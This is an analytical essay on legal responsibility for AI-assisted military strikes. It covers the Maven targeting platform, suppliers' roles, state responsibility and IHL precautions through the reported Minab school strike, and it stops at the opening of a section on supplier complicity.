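# Responsibility for AI-assisted strikes when the state gives the order and a supplier controls the software

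## How control over an AI-assisted strike is divided

An AI-assisted strike is a military attack in which the people who choose and approve the target rely on AI software. A state's armed forces give the order, but private companies often own or run much of what the deciding officer works with, such as the mapping platform, the models that detect vehicles in satellite images and the servers they run on. When a strike kills people whom the law protects, who should answer for it depends partly on who controlled what. The running example is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

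A supplier is a company that provides part of the decision environment, meaning the data, software, models, rankings, displays and anything else a person relies on when approving a strike. The software at issue is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets and leaves the decision to attack to people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts it with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, while the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

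The US military's main system for AI-assisted strikes is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a targeting and command platform that the data-analytics company Palantir built and owns. Maven is one part of a larger procedure for deciding on a strike.

### The targeting cycle

A military normally works through a targeting cycle, a fixed series of steps for developing, approving, attacking and assessing a target. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases, some of which may run at the same time. The cycle covers deliberate targeting, where planners know the target in advance, and dynamic targeting, where a target turns up during current operations and the staff must do the same work much faster.

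In phase 1, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, sets objectives under guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. The commander's instructions set out the priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions forces may take against it, and who may validate targets or approve the final list on the commander's behalf. Software plays a small part in this phase, when staff search databases for known targets that match the objectives.

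In phase 2, target development, intelligence analysts and targeting specialists study an enemy system, such as an air defence network, and identify individual sites within it as candidate targets. For each candidate they open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence, images, and planning and legal information. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate, an optional step that the Joint Chiefs reserve for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have both military and civilian uses. The result does not bind the commander. A validation board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Validated targets go onto a target list, from which the air, land and sea components and other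 bodies nominate the ones they want attacked. A separate no-strike list names protected places, such as schools and hospitals.

As of the 2018 manual, the main software in this phase is the Modernized Integrated Database, the Defense Department's central store of military and target intelligence. It holds the target lists, the no-strike list and the text of the target folders. A program called the Joint Targeting Toolbox helps staff develop and nominate targets.

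In phase 3, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the effects. Weaponeering programs calculate the expected damage from the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's altitude and angle of fall. Trained staff estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision to be based on casualty estimates alone. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

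The commander makes the formal decision in phase 4, approving, rejecting or amending the ranked list of targets after planners have matched aircraft and munitions to it. The components then issue tasking orders to their units, which receive the orders and approved lists through command-and-control systems. In phase 5, the units plan the mission, confirm the target's identity and location, and attack. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Military lawyers should be available to advise at every level of command.

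In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge what the attack achieved and may recommend another. Their reports can automatically update the databases used in the next round.

In 2018 this procedure ran on many separate programs, but Maven has changed that. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. They can now identify a target, work out a course of action and act on it in one system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the same system can process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. One supplier's interface thus covers the process from target development to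 assessment, although the approvals remain where the manual put them.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from the reported Israeli use of similar tools in Gaza that calling such software a mere aid is misleading, because it takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. If they are right, much of the decision is made in phase 2 of the targeting cycle, before a commander sees a list. The Joint Chiefs raised a related concern in 2018, cautioning targeting staff against relying on automation in place of their own expertise.

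### How Maven grew

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision to drone footage, because the military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. The early record is contested. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first uses in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

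The Maven Smart System came out of that project. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reported that the Pentagon had awarded Palantir a $13 million contract for the system without competition, on the ground that only Palantir could supply the proprietary software. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend access to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling by $795 million, to more than $1 billion (DefenseScoop, 2025, *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*).

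Use of Maven then grew with the war in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials who run a programme have reason to praise it, so the strike figure is better evidence of how heavily the military relied on Maven than of how well it worked.

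Inside the Pentagon, responsibility for the Maven Smart System has moved several times. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and mapping, ran the image-related work, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text-based functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered all oversight of the system moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office and directed that Maven become a programme of record, with its own place in the defence budget. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, traces these changes and is the fullest public account of the system's parts, though it relies on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations.

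### The layers of the decision environment

An officer looking at Maven sees one map, but the system behind it has several layers with different owners, who differ in what they can change or inspect.

The source data and the target databases mostly belong to the state. Government analysts write and correct the entries, and authorised users across the commands can query them. The agencies that keep the databases have the access and authority to find and fix outdated entries. However, some of the data is commercial. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a growing trade with data brokers, which gather information from phone apps, social media and cars and sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from brokers. A buyer can inspect the data it receives but will often know less than the broker about how it was collected and what is missing.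 The number of feeds also makes checking harder. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whom CSIS cites.

The military gets imagery from its own drones and satellites and from companies that sell satellite pictures. Military staff annotate the pictures and file them in the target folders, so they control the labels even where a company owns the satellite. They cannot look at every picture, so software has to select which ones they see. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

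Object-recognition models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has been responsible for producing these models, and private firms have done part of the work. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) names Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai among the firms involved after Google left. Whoever retrains a model changes what it will detect. Users can compare a box with the picture beneath it and accept or reject the label, but to check for objects the model failed to mark, they have to go through the footage themselves.

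Palantir owns the platform that joins these layers. Toh and Mullins write that the company licenses it to the US military and its allies, although public money paid for its development. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), for example, announces a licence that gives every Marine access. The platform determines which sources appear together on the map, which aircraft or other strike assets an algorithm proposes for a given target, and in what order. Palantir can change all this in its code. The military can change some of it too, since one tool, Maven Logic, lets users build and release their own functions without programming. Stanley has said that operational staff rework the process after his office sends out new algorithms. A bad ranking could therefore originate with the company, the Pentagon's AI office or a unit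 that built its own function.

The state's ability to inspect the platform is less clear. Toh and Ayoub ask whether the Pentagon has enough access to data from proprietary systems to test and monitor them. They do not show that it lacks such access to Maven, and their account does not include the contract terms that would settle the point.

Maven also uses large language models, which process and generate text. Palantir connects them to Maven through a product it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Officers can ask them questions in ordinary language, and the models can process thousands of detections from the vision models to find patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model from a leading AI company on classified networks, and it provided these functions in Maven from late 2024. By October 2026, Toh and Mullins also listed models from OpenAI and other companies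 among the platform's tools. The developer owns and trains the model. Palantir or the military can choose which model to connect from the short list available on classified networks, and can write the instructions it receives.

A company that hosts military software can affect whether it runs without having any say in which target appears on the map. In 2022 the Defense Department awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a contract worth up to $9 billion for cloud services, meaning storage and computing power in the companies' data centres. A Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The department has asked Congress to fund centres that the government would own and contractors would operate.

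Updates and support are easy to overlook because diagrams don't show them separately. A new model version or a changed default can alter what every user sees even when the commander's orders stay the same. Support staff also teach officers what a score or label means, and a poor explanation can mislead them as badly as a poor model. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) treats maintenance, updates and emergency shutdown plans as part of running a military AI system after delivery.

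### Developers, integrators and users

Müller and colleagues divide the people who work with such a system into developers, integrators and users. Developers build the AI. Integrators fit it into the existing equipment and organisation, tell developers what the work requires, and make sure that users understand the output. Users act on that output. Müller and colleagues argue that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or a user error and forget the integrator, whose work is invisible as long as it goes well.

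Developer, integrator and user are roles, and one organization may hold several. In Maven, Anthropic is a developer, the officers are users, and Palantir is both the platform's developer and its main integrator. The government also does integration work, because its offices oversee the system and decide how it fits into military procedure.

Müller and colleagues hold that errors in decisions on whether to go to war are close to impossible to prove, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Their point applies poorly to a single strike, because investigators can often establish what a building was and what the target folder recorded about it. They have more difficulty tracing a wrong entry or a missed warning back to the developer, integrator or user who could have prevented it.

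### What each party controls

Only the state has the authority to order the strike. The commander holds that authority, may delegate parts of it, and must refer some cases to the Secretary of Defense or the President. No supplier has decision-making authority at any phase of the targeting cycle.

Control over what the deciding officer sees is shared far more widely than the authority to decide. Intelligence agencies have some of this control through the databases, model developers through training, Palantir through the interface, and military users through the functions they build. It does not give them authority over the decision, since the officer may reject anything on the screen. But the officer can weigh only information that appears on the screen or comes from another source, and with hundreds of targets a day there may be little time to look elsewhere.

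A supplier's power to withdraw or alter its service applies to the whole system, and the supplier can use it without knowing of any particular strike. Google used this power when it left Project Maven. The project survived because Palantir stepped in, which suggests that the power is weaker when the state can find a replacement quickly. In 2026, the Pentagon could not quickly replace language models on classified networks. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily activate others. The state has similar power, since it can end a contract or refuse to renew a licence.

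### The positions in dispute

People who agree on these facts still disagree about who should be held responsible when a strike goes wrong. Some hold that the state is responsible, because its officers set the criteria, validated the target and gave the order. Others hold that suppliers share the responsibility. In their view, a company or executive who knowingly helped an unlawful attack could be criminally liable, and a supplier could owe damages if its defective product contributed to the harm. Still others think that current law leaves a gap, because many people may each contribute a little to a wrongful strike without any of them meeting the legal conditions for liability.

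The dispute over who may set limits on the software's use in advance is separate from the dispute over who is responsible for a strike. It became public in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. Someone who holds the state solely responsible for its strikes may still think a company is free to refuse certain work, and someone who wants suppliers to pay for harm may still oppose giving them any say over military policy.

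## The view that the state bears responsibility

People who hold the state responsible argue that buying software from a supplier does not change the state's responsibility. International law treats what a state's officers do with maps, models and servers as the state's own act, whoever supplied them. If a product gave the officers wrong information, the state may have a claim against the supplier under their contract, but that claim does not reduce what the state owes to the people it attacked.

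The argument relies on the existing international law of state responsibility, which determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it must do afterwards. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 59 provisions, usually called the 2001 Articles. Courts and tribunals mostly treat the Articles, which are not a treaty, as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) lists 154 instances in which courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles or the Commission's commentary on them by January 2010.

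Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats an act by a person or body as an act of the state. The obligations come from other law, here mainly IHL. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone meant harm unless the obligation itself requires intent, an exception that matters when an officer makes an honest mistake. A state also cannot defend itself by showing that its own law allowed the act, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether the act was wrongful.

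### Whose act the strike is

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state. The International Law Commission defined "organ" widely to include every branch of government and every rank, from ministers to minor officials, as long as they act in their official capacity. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, finds no difficulty in applying this rule to a state's regular forces when they fight with the aid of AI, since they are plainly organs. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, similarly makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The Commission reads this as covering acts that violate orders, and Article 7 of the 2001 Articles applies the same principle to all state organs.

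This covers nearly everyone who handles a target in the targeting cycle. The intelligence analyst who labels a building, the targeting officer who nominates it, the military lawyer who reviews it, the commander who approves it and the crew that fires the missile all act for the state. A claimant can therefore establish that the strike was the state's act without showing that the supplier's conduct was too. The purchase of the software is also an act of the state, since according to the commentary published by the United Nations, a state acts when one of its organs makes a contract.

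In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that AI raises no special problem for state responsibility. The commander, who is a state organ, has to authorise the attack in accordance with international humanitarian law. In her account, attribution depends on a legal rule and does not require proof of causation, so nobody has to trace the deaths back through the software. If the commander received wrong information, it makes no legal difference whether it came from an advanced AI system or a human sentry. The legal test is whether the commander did what the law requires to verify the target.

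Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, holds that attribution requires human conduct that helped to cause the breach. Where an operator can see the target directly and uses software only as an aid, the operator's own acts are enough. Where an air defence system fires automatically, she looks to the people who decided to switch it on and set its limits. Decision-support systems fall between these cases. An officer may have the formal power to reject a recommendation but no real ability to assess it, because the system works at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. Boutin then relies on the conduct of the officials who chose to adopt and deploy the system, since they were in a position to ask what it could and could not do. She concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility, because these officials are also state organs.

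Boutin's doubt about the operator seems overstated for a system like Maven. An officer who approves a target without being able to check it has still approved it, and the failure to check may itself violate IHL. The Commission's commentary requires an event to be sufficiently connected to the state's conduct, which is slightly more than Pacholska's account suggests, but an order to fire easily meets that test. Boutin's argument is more useful for identifying which officials went wrong. If hundreds of targets a day left officers no time to check, the people who designed that process may be more at fault than the officer on shift.

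Both scholars also consider future weapons that could change their own rules of operation. Pacholska suggests treating such a weapon as an agent of the state, partly because it seems unfair to court-martial a commander when a properly tested system fails. Boutin thinks this would be possible but warns that it would support the idea of machines as legal persons, and would rather keep people in control. Decision-support systems do not raise this problem, since a person decides whether to attack.

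The state's responsibility does not make it the only responsible party. The Commission expressly left aside the responsibility of individuals and companies, and Boutin and Pacholska both treat state and individual responsibility as existing together. The claim that suppliers owe nothing because the state is responsible therefore needs support from outside the 2001 Articles.

### When the supplier's own conduct matters

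As a rule, a company's acts are not acts of the state, even if the state owns the company. Article 5 makes an exception for bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary gives the examples of a security firm whose guards run a prison and have powers of detention and discipline, and a railway company with police powers. The railway company's use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. Maddocks explains that the exception is meant to stop states from escaping responsibility by outsourcing work that their own organs traditionally did.

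Selling a targeting platform looks much more like a commercial activity than an exercise of governmental authority. Training a model, hosting a database and sending out an update are commercial services, even when the customer is an army. The answer could change if contractor staff ran part of the targeting, for instance by validating targets or deciding which ones reached the commander, because choosing whom to attack is a clearly governmental function. Even then, a claimant would have to show that the state's law specifically gave the contractor that authority, and the commentary calls the category narrow. A claimant who showed this would not need to prove that the state controlled each decision, and the state would remain responsible when the contractor exceeded its powers.

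Article 8 covers private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels it had funded and supplied in Nicaragua, but not for everything they did. The United States would have been responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had had effective control of the operations in which those abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control, which requires a state to help plan and supervise a group's military operations as well as fund and equip it.

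Zigane prefers the looser test for AI because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. However, she is discussing armed groups, and according to the commentary, the 1999 case concerned individual criminal responsibility, not state responsibility. With a supplier, it is easier to ask what the person was doing at the time. If an officer tells a Palantir engineer to change how Maven ranks targets during an operation, the engineer is acting on the state's instructions. A developer who trained a model a year earlier, to the company's own design, was probably not acting on the state's instructions, even if the company depends heavily on military contracts.

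Attributing the supplier's conduct to the state would matter most where the officers had done nothing wrong. Suppose the supplier's image analyst sees a playground in a recent photograph and fails to report it, and every officer reasonably relies on the analyst's work. If the analyst's conduct is attributable to the state, the state itself had the information and ignored it. If not, the state can say that its officers made an honest mistake, and the claimant has to argue that the officers should have arranged a second check.

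### What the law requires of an attack

Attribution is only half of a wrongful act. The strike must also breach an obligation, and three rules of IHL are relevant here.

The principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage, "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building is not a military objective merely because it was a barracks ten years ago. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a place such as a school is civilian.

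The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether an attack breaches the rule depends on what the attacker could foresee, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take beforehand. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available.

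Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage of using such software, not only when a person approves its output. Forces first decide which kinds of people or objects they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method for sorting possible targets and the features to sort by, and do the sorting. A bad choice at any of these stages can put civilians on the target list before an officer sees it. If Wolf is right, a state cannot satisfy Article 57 just by having a careful officer review the final list.

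The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, so these rules bind it only to the extent that they are also customary law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the definition of a military objective and the precautions in Article 57 as custom that binds the United States. It also applies distinction and proportionality to US forces. Wolf is slightly more cautious and calls the duty to verify "likely" custom. The presumption that a school is civilian also appears in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. The United States' absence from the treaty therefore makes little difference in the Minab case.

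### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

Pacholska uses an invented case to ask whether a state breaks the law when everyone involved follows the rules as well as they can but civilians are still killed. A military base uses an AI-enabled defence system that identifies approaching threats. Villagers fleeing an attack at night come towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. The system flags them as hostile. The commander asks human sentries to confirm this, they do, and the commander orders fire.

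One view is that a state violates the rule of distinction even when it strikes civilians by mistake, because the rule is objective and requires the target to actually be a military objective. Supporters of this view note that Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to have acted wilfully for the grave breach of attacking civilians, but has no such requirement in the wording of the basic rule. Just Security takes broadly this view of the international rule and holds that a sincere but negligent belief about the target does not make a strike lawful, though it may reduce the blame.

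The opposing argument is that "directing" an attack against civilians implies some intent to attack them, and that an honest and reasonable mistake removes that intent. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies ever to judge states for breaches of IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no breach, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the UK High Court described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, though arguably only in passing. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. The Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, provides a further argument, since it requires a court to judge a commander on the facts as they appeared at the time.

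Pacholska finds the second position defensible and better supported, although she calls the support modest. She rejects one argument for it. States often compensate the victims of mistakes *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal responsibility, and some scholars infer that such mistakes are lawful. But states also pay *ex gratia* after obvious violations, so these payments do not show that the mistakes were lawful. The 2001 Articles do not settle the dispute either, because under them whether intent or knowledge matters depends on the obligation in question.

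Even the lenient view protects only reasonable mistakes, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. A commander who skipped a feasible check has breached the duty to take precautions, whichever reading of distinction is correct. According to Pacholska, an unintended attack that follows a failure to take precautions commonly counts as a breach of both the precautions and distinction rules. Pacholska's example is a US aircraft's 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which the US military investigated.

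On the lenient view, faulty software can therefore excuse a state from a breach of distinction if relying on the software was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable depends on what the state knew about the system's errors, how it had tested the system, and whether another source was available. The defence is weak if nobody had checked how often the software was wrong.

A state might instead describe the fault as a technical failure. Lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction, such as a missile that veers off course, as *force majeure*, an event that excuses otherwise wrongful conduct. In the Centre for International Law's unofficial edition of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), Article 23 limits this excuse to an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to perform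 the obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or the state had assumed the risk.

Pacholska leaves open whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, but warns against treating every AI malfunction as a technical error. Article 23, on *force majeure*, supports her caution. Armies know that recognition models sometimes mislabel objects, so an ordinary misidentification is hardly unforeseen, and a state that uses such a model in targeting has arguably accepted the risk. Nor does mislabelling a building make it impossible to check the building again. Even where *force majeure* applies, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material loss.

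### The Minab strike

Three missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab during morning classes. Just Security reports at least 165 deaths, somewhat more than Woodcock and Dorsey do. The school stood beside a lawful target, a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been part of that base. Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off, the watchtowers were removed, public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled it as military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that data to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

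These facts come from satellite images, press reports and a preliminary US military inquiry, which found that American forces were likely responsible. The Pentagon had not finished its investigation when Just Security wrote. Investigators were examining whether an AI-assisted system had played a part, though officials had called this unlikely.

Attributing the strike to the United States is the easiest part of the case, because the agency that kept the label, the command that prepared the target and the navy that fired the Tomahawk missiles are all organs of the US state. If Maven displayed the old label, its supplier's conduct would also have contributed to the strike, but the strike would still be attributable to the state, just as it would be if no AI had been involved.

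The school was a civilian object, so on the objective reading the strike breached the rule of distinction. The United States would answer that its officers believed in good faith that they were attacking a military building. That belief must also have been reasonable, which depends on the precautions they took. Proportionality also depends on whether the planners took enough care to find out who was inside. If they thought the building was an unoccupied military facility, they may have expected few civilian deaths, and the attack could have seemed proportionate to them.

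The strongest ground for state responsibility is therefore the duty to take precautions. Just Security argues that using years-old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible when the target is a fixed building in a place that US forces could observe. Ordinary commercial satellite pictures showed the change, and the school had been online for years. The United States could reply that its staff had to prepare a great many targets and could not recheck every entry. That reply is much weaker for a building that had been a school for about a decade and was hit in the opening wave of a campaign than for a target that appeared suddenly while troops were under fire. American doctrine calls for current data and a review of all sources. The risk was also familiar, since the United States had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated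 map.

The published investigation could still change this assessment. If it showed that officers had studied recent images and misread them, the US argument that the mistake was reasonable would be much stronger. If they never looked at recent images, it is difficult to see how the mistake could be reasonable. The involvement of a military lawyer does little to help the US case, because a legal review based on the same old label would not have caught the error.

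After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If US officers knew by then that they had struck a school, or if the second and third missiles followed a preset sequence that nobody reassessed, the United States may also have failed to take constant care.

State responsibility does not require proof of a war crime, which has a much stricter mental element. The United States also could not avoid responsibility by claiming self-defence, even if the claim were valid, because the International Law Commission's commentary is clear that self-defence does not excuse breaches of international humanitarian law.

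### Whether a state can answer for what it cannot see

Critics object that this view assumes the state understands its own tools. A supplier may withhold the code, training data and test results. Even with full access, nobody may be able to explain why a model produced a particular result. International humanitarian law (IHL) requires only what is feasible, and a commander cannot feasibly inspect a closed model. The critics argue that the state therefore escapes a finding of breach because the supplier controls the information, so placing all the responsibility on the state leaves victims without a remedy.

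Boutin argues that the state's duties begin long before the strike. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and she reads this as a duty to develop and buy only systems that can comply with IHL. A state that buys from a company must test the product and diligently seek information about it, even if the product is complex or protected by commercial secrecy. "Wilful blindness is not an excuse for non-compliance," she writes. If testing shows that a system cannot comply, the state must stop the project or give people a larger part in the decision. A separate rule on the legal review of new weapons supports the same conclusion. Because a breach does not require damage, a state could violate these duties before any strike takes place.

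This view focuses on the procurement officials, who had months to review the contract, rather than the commander, who had only minutes to decide on the strike. The officials could have demanded test results, access for inspectors or a log of changes to the model, and they could have refused to sign. A state that accepts a contract without any of these safeguards has chosen to remain uninformed about the software, and it would be odd if that choice improved its legal position.

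This reply does not answer the objection when a fault is hidden and reasonable testing would not reveal it. The duties Boutin describes are duties of diligence, so a state that tested carefully and still missed a fault may have breached nothing. Her account of what these duties require of AI buyers is also an interpretation of a very general treaty obligation. She acknowledges that diligence may not be enough for unpredictable systems and raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a state would pay for the harm even if it had taken care. States would have to agree on new rules for that.

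In the Minab case, a supplier's secrecy does not appear to have prevented the United States from catching the error. On the facts reported so far, the error was a label in a government database, and the evidence against it was an image that anyone could buy.

### Investigation, compensation and enforcement

A state must investigate a credible allegation of a serious violation. Just Security derives this duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and Rule 158 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's customary law study. However, Rule 158 concerns suspected war crimes, and Just Security doubts that Minab was one. The US military's own rules are a firmer basis because they require reporting and investigation of any possible violation of the law of war, not only suspected war crimes. A useful investigation of an AI-assisted strike would have to preserve what the officers saw, including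 the software version and the age of the data behind each label.

A responsible state must also stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, offer assurances of non-repetition if circumstances call for them, and make reparation through restitution, compensation and satisfaction, which can mean an acknowledgement or an apology. Boutin notes that these duties arise even if nobody makes a claim. After a strike like the one on Minab, restitution is impossible for the dead, so reparation would consist mainly of compensation and an admission of responsibility. A serious assurance of non-repetition would have to address the cause, for example by requiring a recent image of every target before Maven or any other system can display it as valid.

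As the injured state, Iran could invoke US responsibility. Other states could do so too, because the basic rules of IHL are obligations owed to the international community as a whole. Under Article 54, these other states may take lawful measures to end a breach. Zigane suggests these could include suspending arms exports or restricting access to the digital infrastructure that military AI runs on.

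In practice, states rarely do any of this. Zigane attributes their reluctance to alliances, military ties and the money in the arms trade. Courts offer little more, because bodies with the power to decide such claims, like the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission, are very rare. Often only the state that carried out the attack has the facts. After Minab, the US president at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called for an independent investigation. If the United States neither accepts responsibility nor lets an outside body decide, the families may have to rely on whatever it chooses to pay them *ex gratia*.

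## The view that suppliers can be criminally responsible

State responsibility creates duties for a government, such as paying compensation, while criminal law can send individuals to prison. People who want to prosecute suppliers argue that criminal law already covers anyone who knowingly helps to commit a war crime, including an executive who wears no uniform, gives no orders and is far from the fighting. On this view, a director who learns that an army is using the company's software to attack civilians and keeps supplying it has chosen to help. Courts have convicted suppliers of poison on this basis since 1946.

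Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, gives a reason to apply the same law to AI companies. Their systems shape the options an officer chooses from, so the causes of an unlawful strike may include training data and design choices from long before. She wants courts to take those earlier choices into account when they interpret existing concepts such as control, knowledge and foreseeability, and she does not ask for new crimes. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, calls technologists, engineers and defence contractors complicit in the weaponisation of data, but that is a moral and political charge. A prosecutor has to prove a crime, an act that assisted it, and a particular defendant's state of mind.

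### The underlying war crime

To convict a supplier as an accomplice, a prosecutor must show that someone else, usually an officer, committed or attempted a war crime, although that person need not have stood trial. *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, a decision of the European Court of Human Rights, records that a Dutch court convicted a chemicals dealer, the only defendant, of helping Saddam Hussein, Ali Hassan al-Majid and one or more unnamed others.

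Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lists the war crimes that the Court can try. They include intentionally directing an attack against civilians, civilian objects or school buildings, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) explains that knowledge means being aware of a fact, or being aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

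Scharf and Bazzy ask whether an officer who relied on faulty AI intelligence made a reasonable mistake. Article 32 of the Rome Statute is more generous, because an honest mistake of fact does not have to be reasonable to be a defence, as long as it means that the defendant lacked the required intent or knowledge. An unreasonable mistake can therefore put a state in breach of its duty to take precautions without making the officer guilty of a war crime under the Statute. In the Minab case, if the officers believed the old label, they did not intend to attack a school, and no supplier could be their accomplice, however bad the software was. If the investigation found that an officer knew about the pupils and approved the strike anyway, the question of a supplier's guilt would arise.

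Some courts accept less than full intent. In its 2003 judgment against the general who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. A national court that followed this reading could convict a commander who knew of a serious risk that the targets were civilians and attacked anyway.

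It is harder to decide whether a commander who knows a system's error rate intends the attacks on civilians that result. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza for their similarity to militants, was wrong up to ten percent of the time, and that analysts often spent twenty seconds on each target. At a ten percent error rate, an army that approved 1,000 names would wrongly include about 100 people. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would be attacked in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the officer believed each person was probably a militant. The prosecutor's argument is stronger when the commander knew the rate and had time for better checks, but it stretches Article 8's requirement that an attack be "intentionally" directed against civilians.

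### What counts as criminal help

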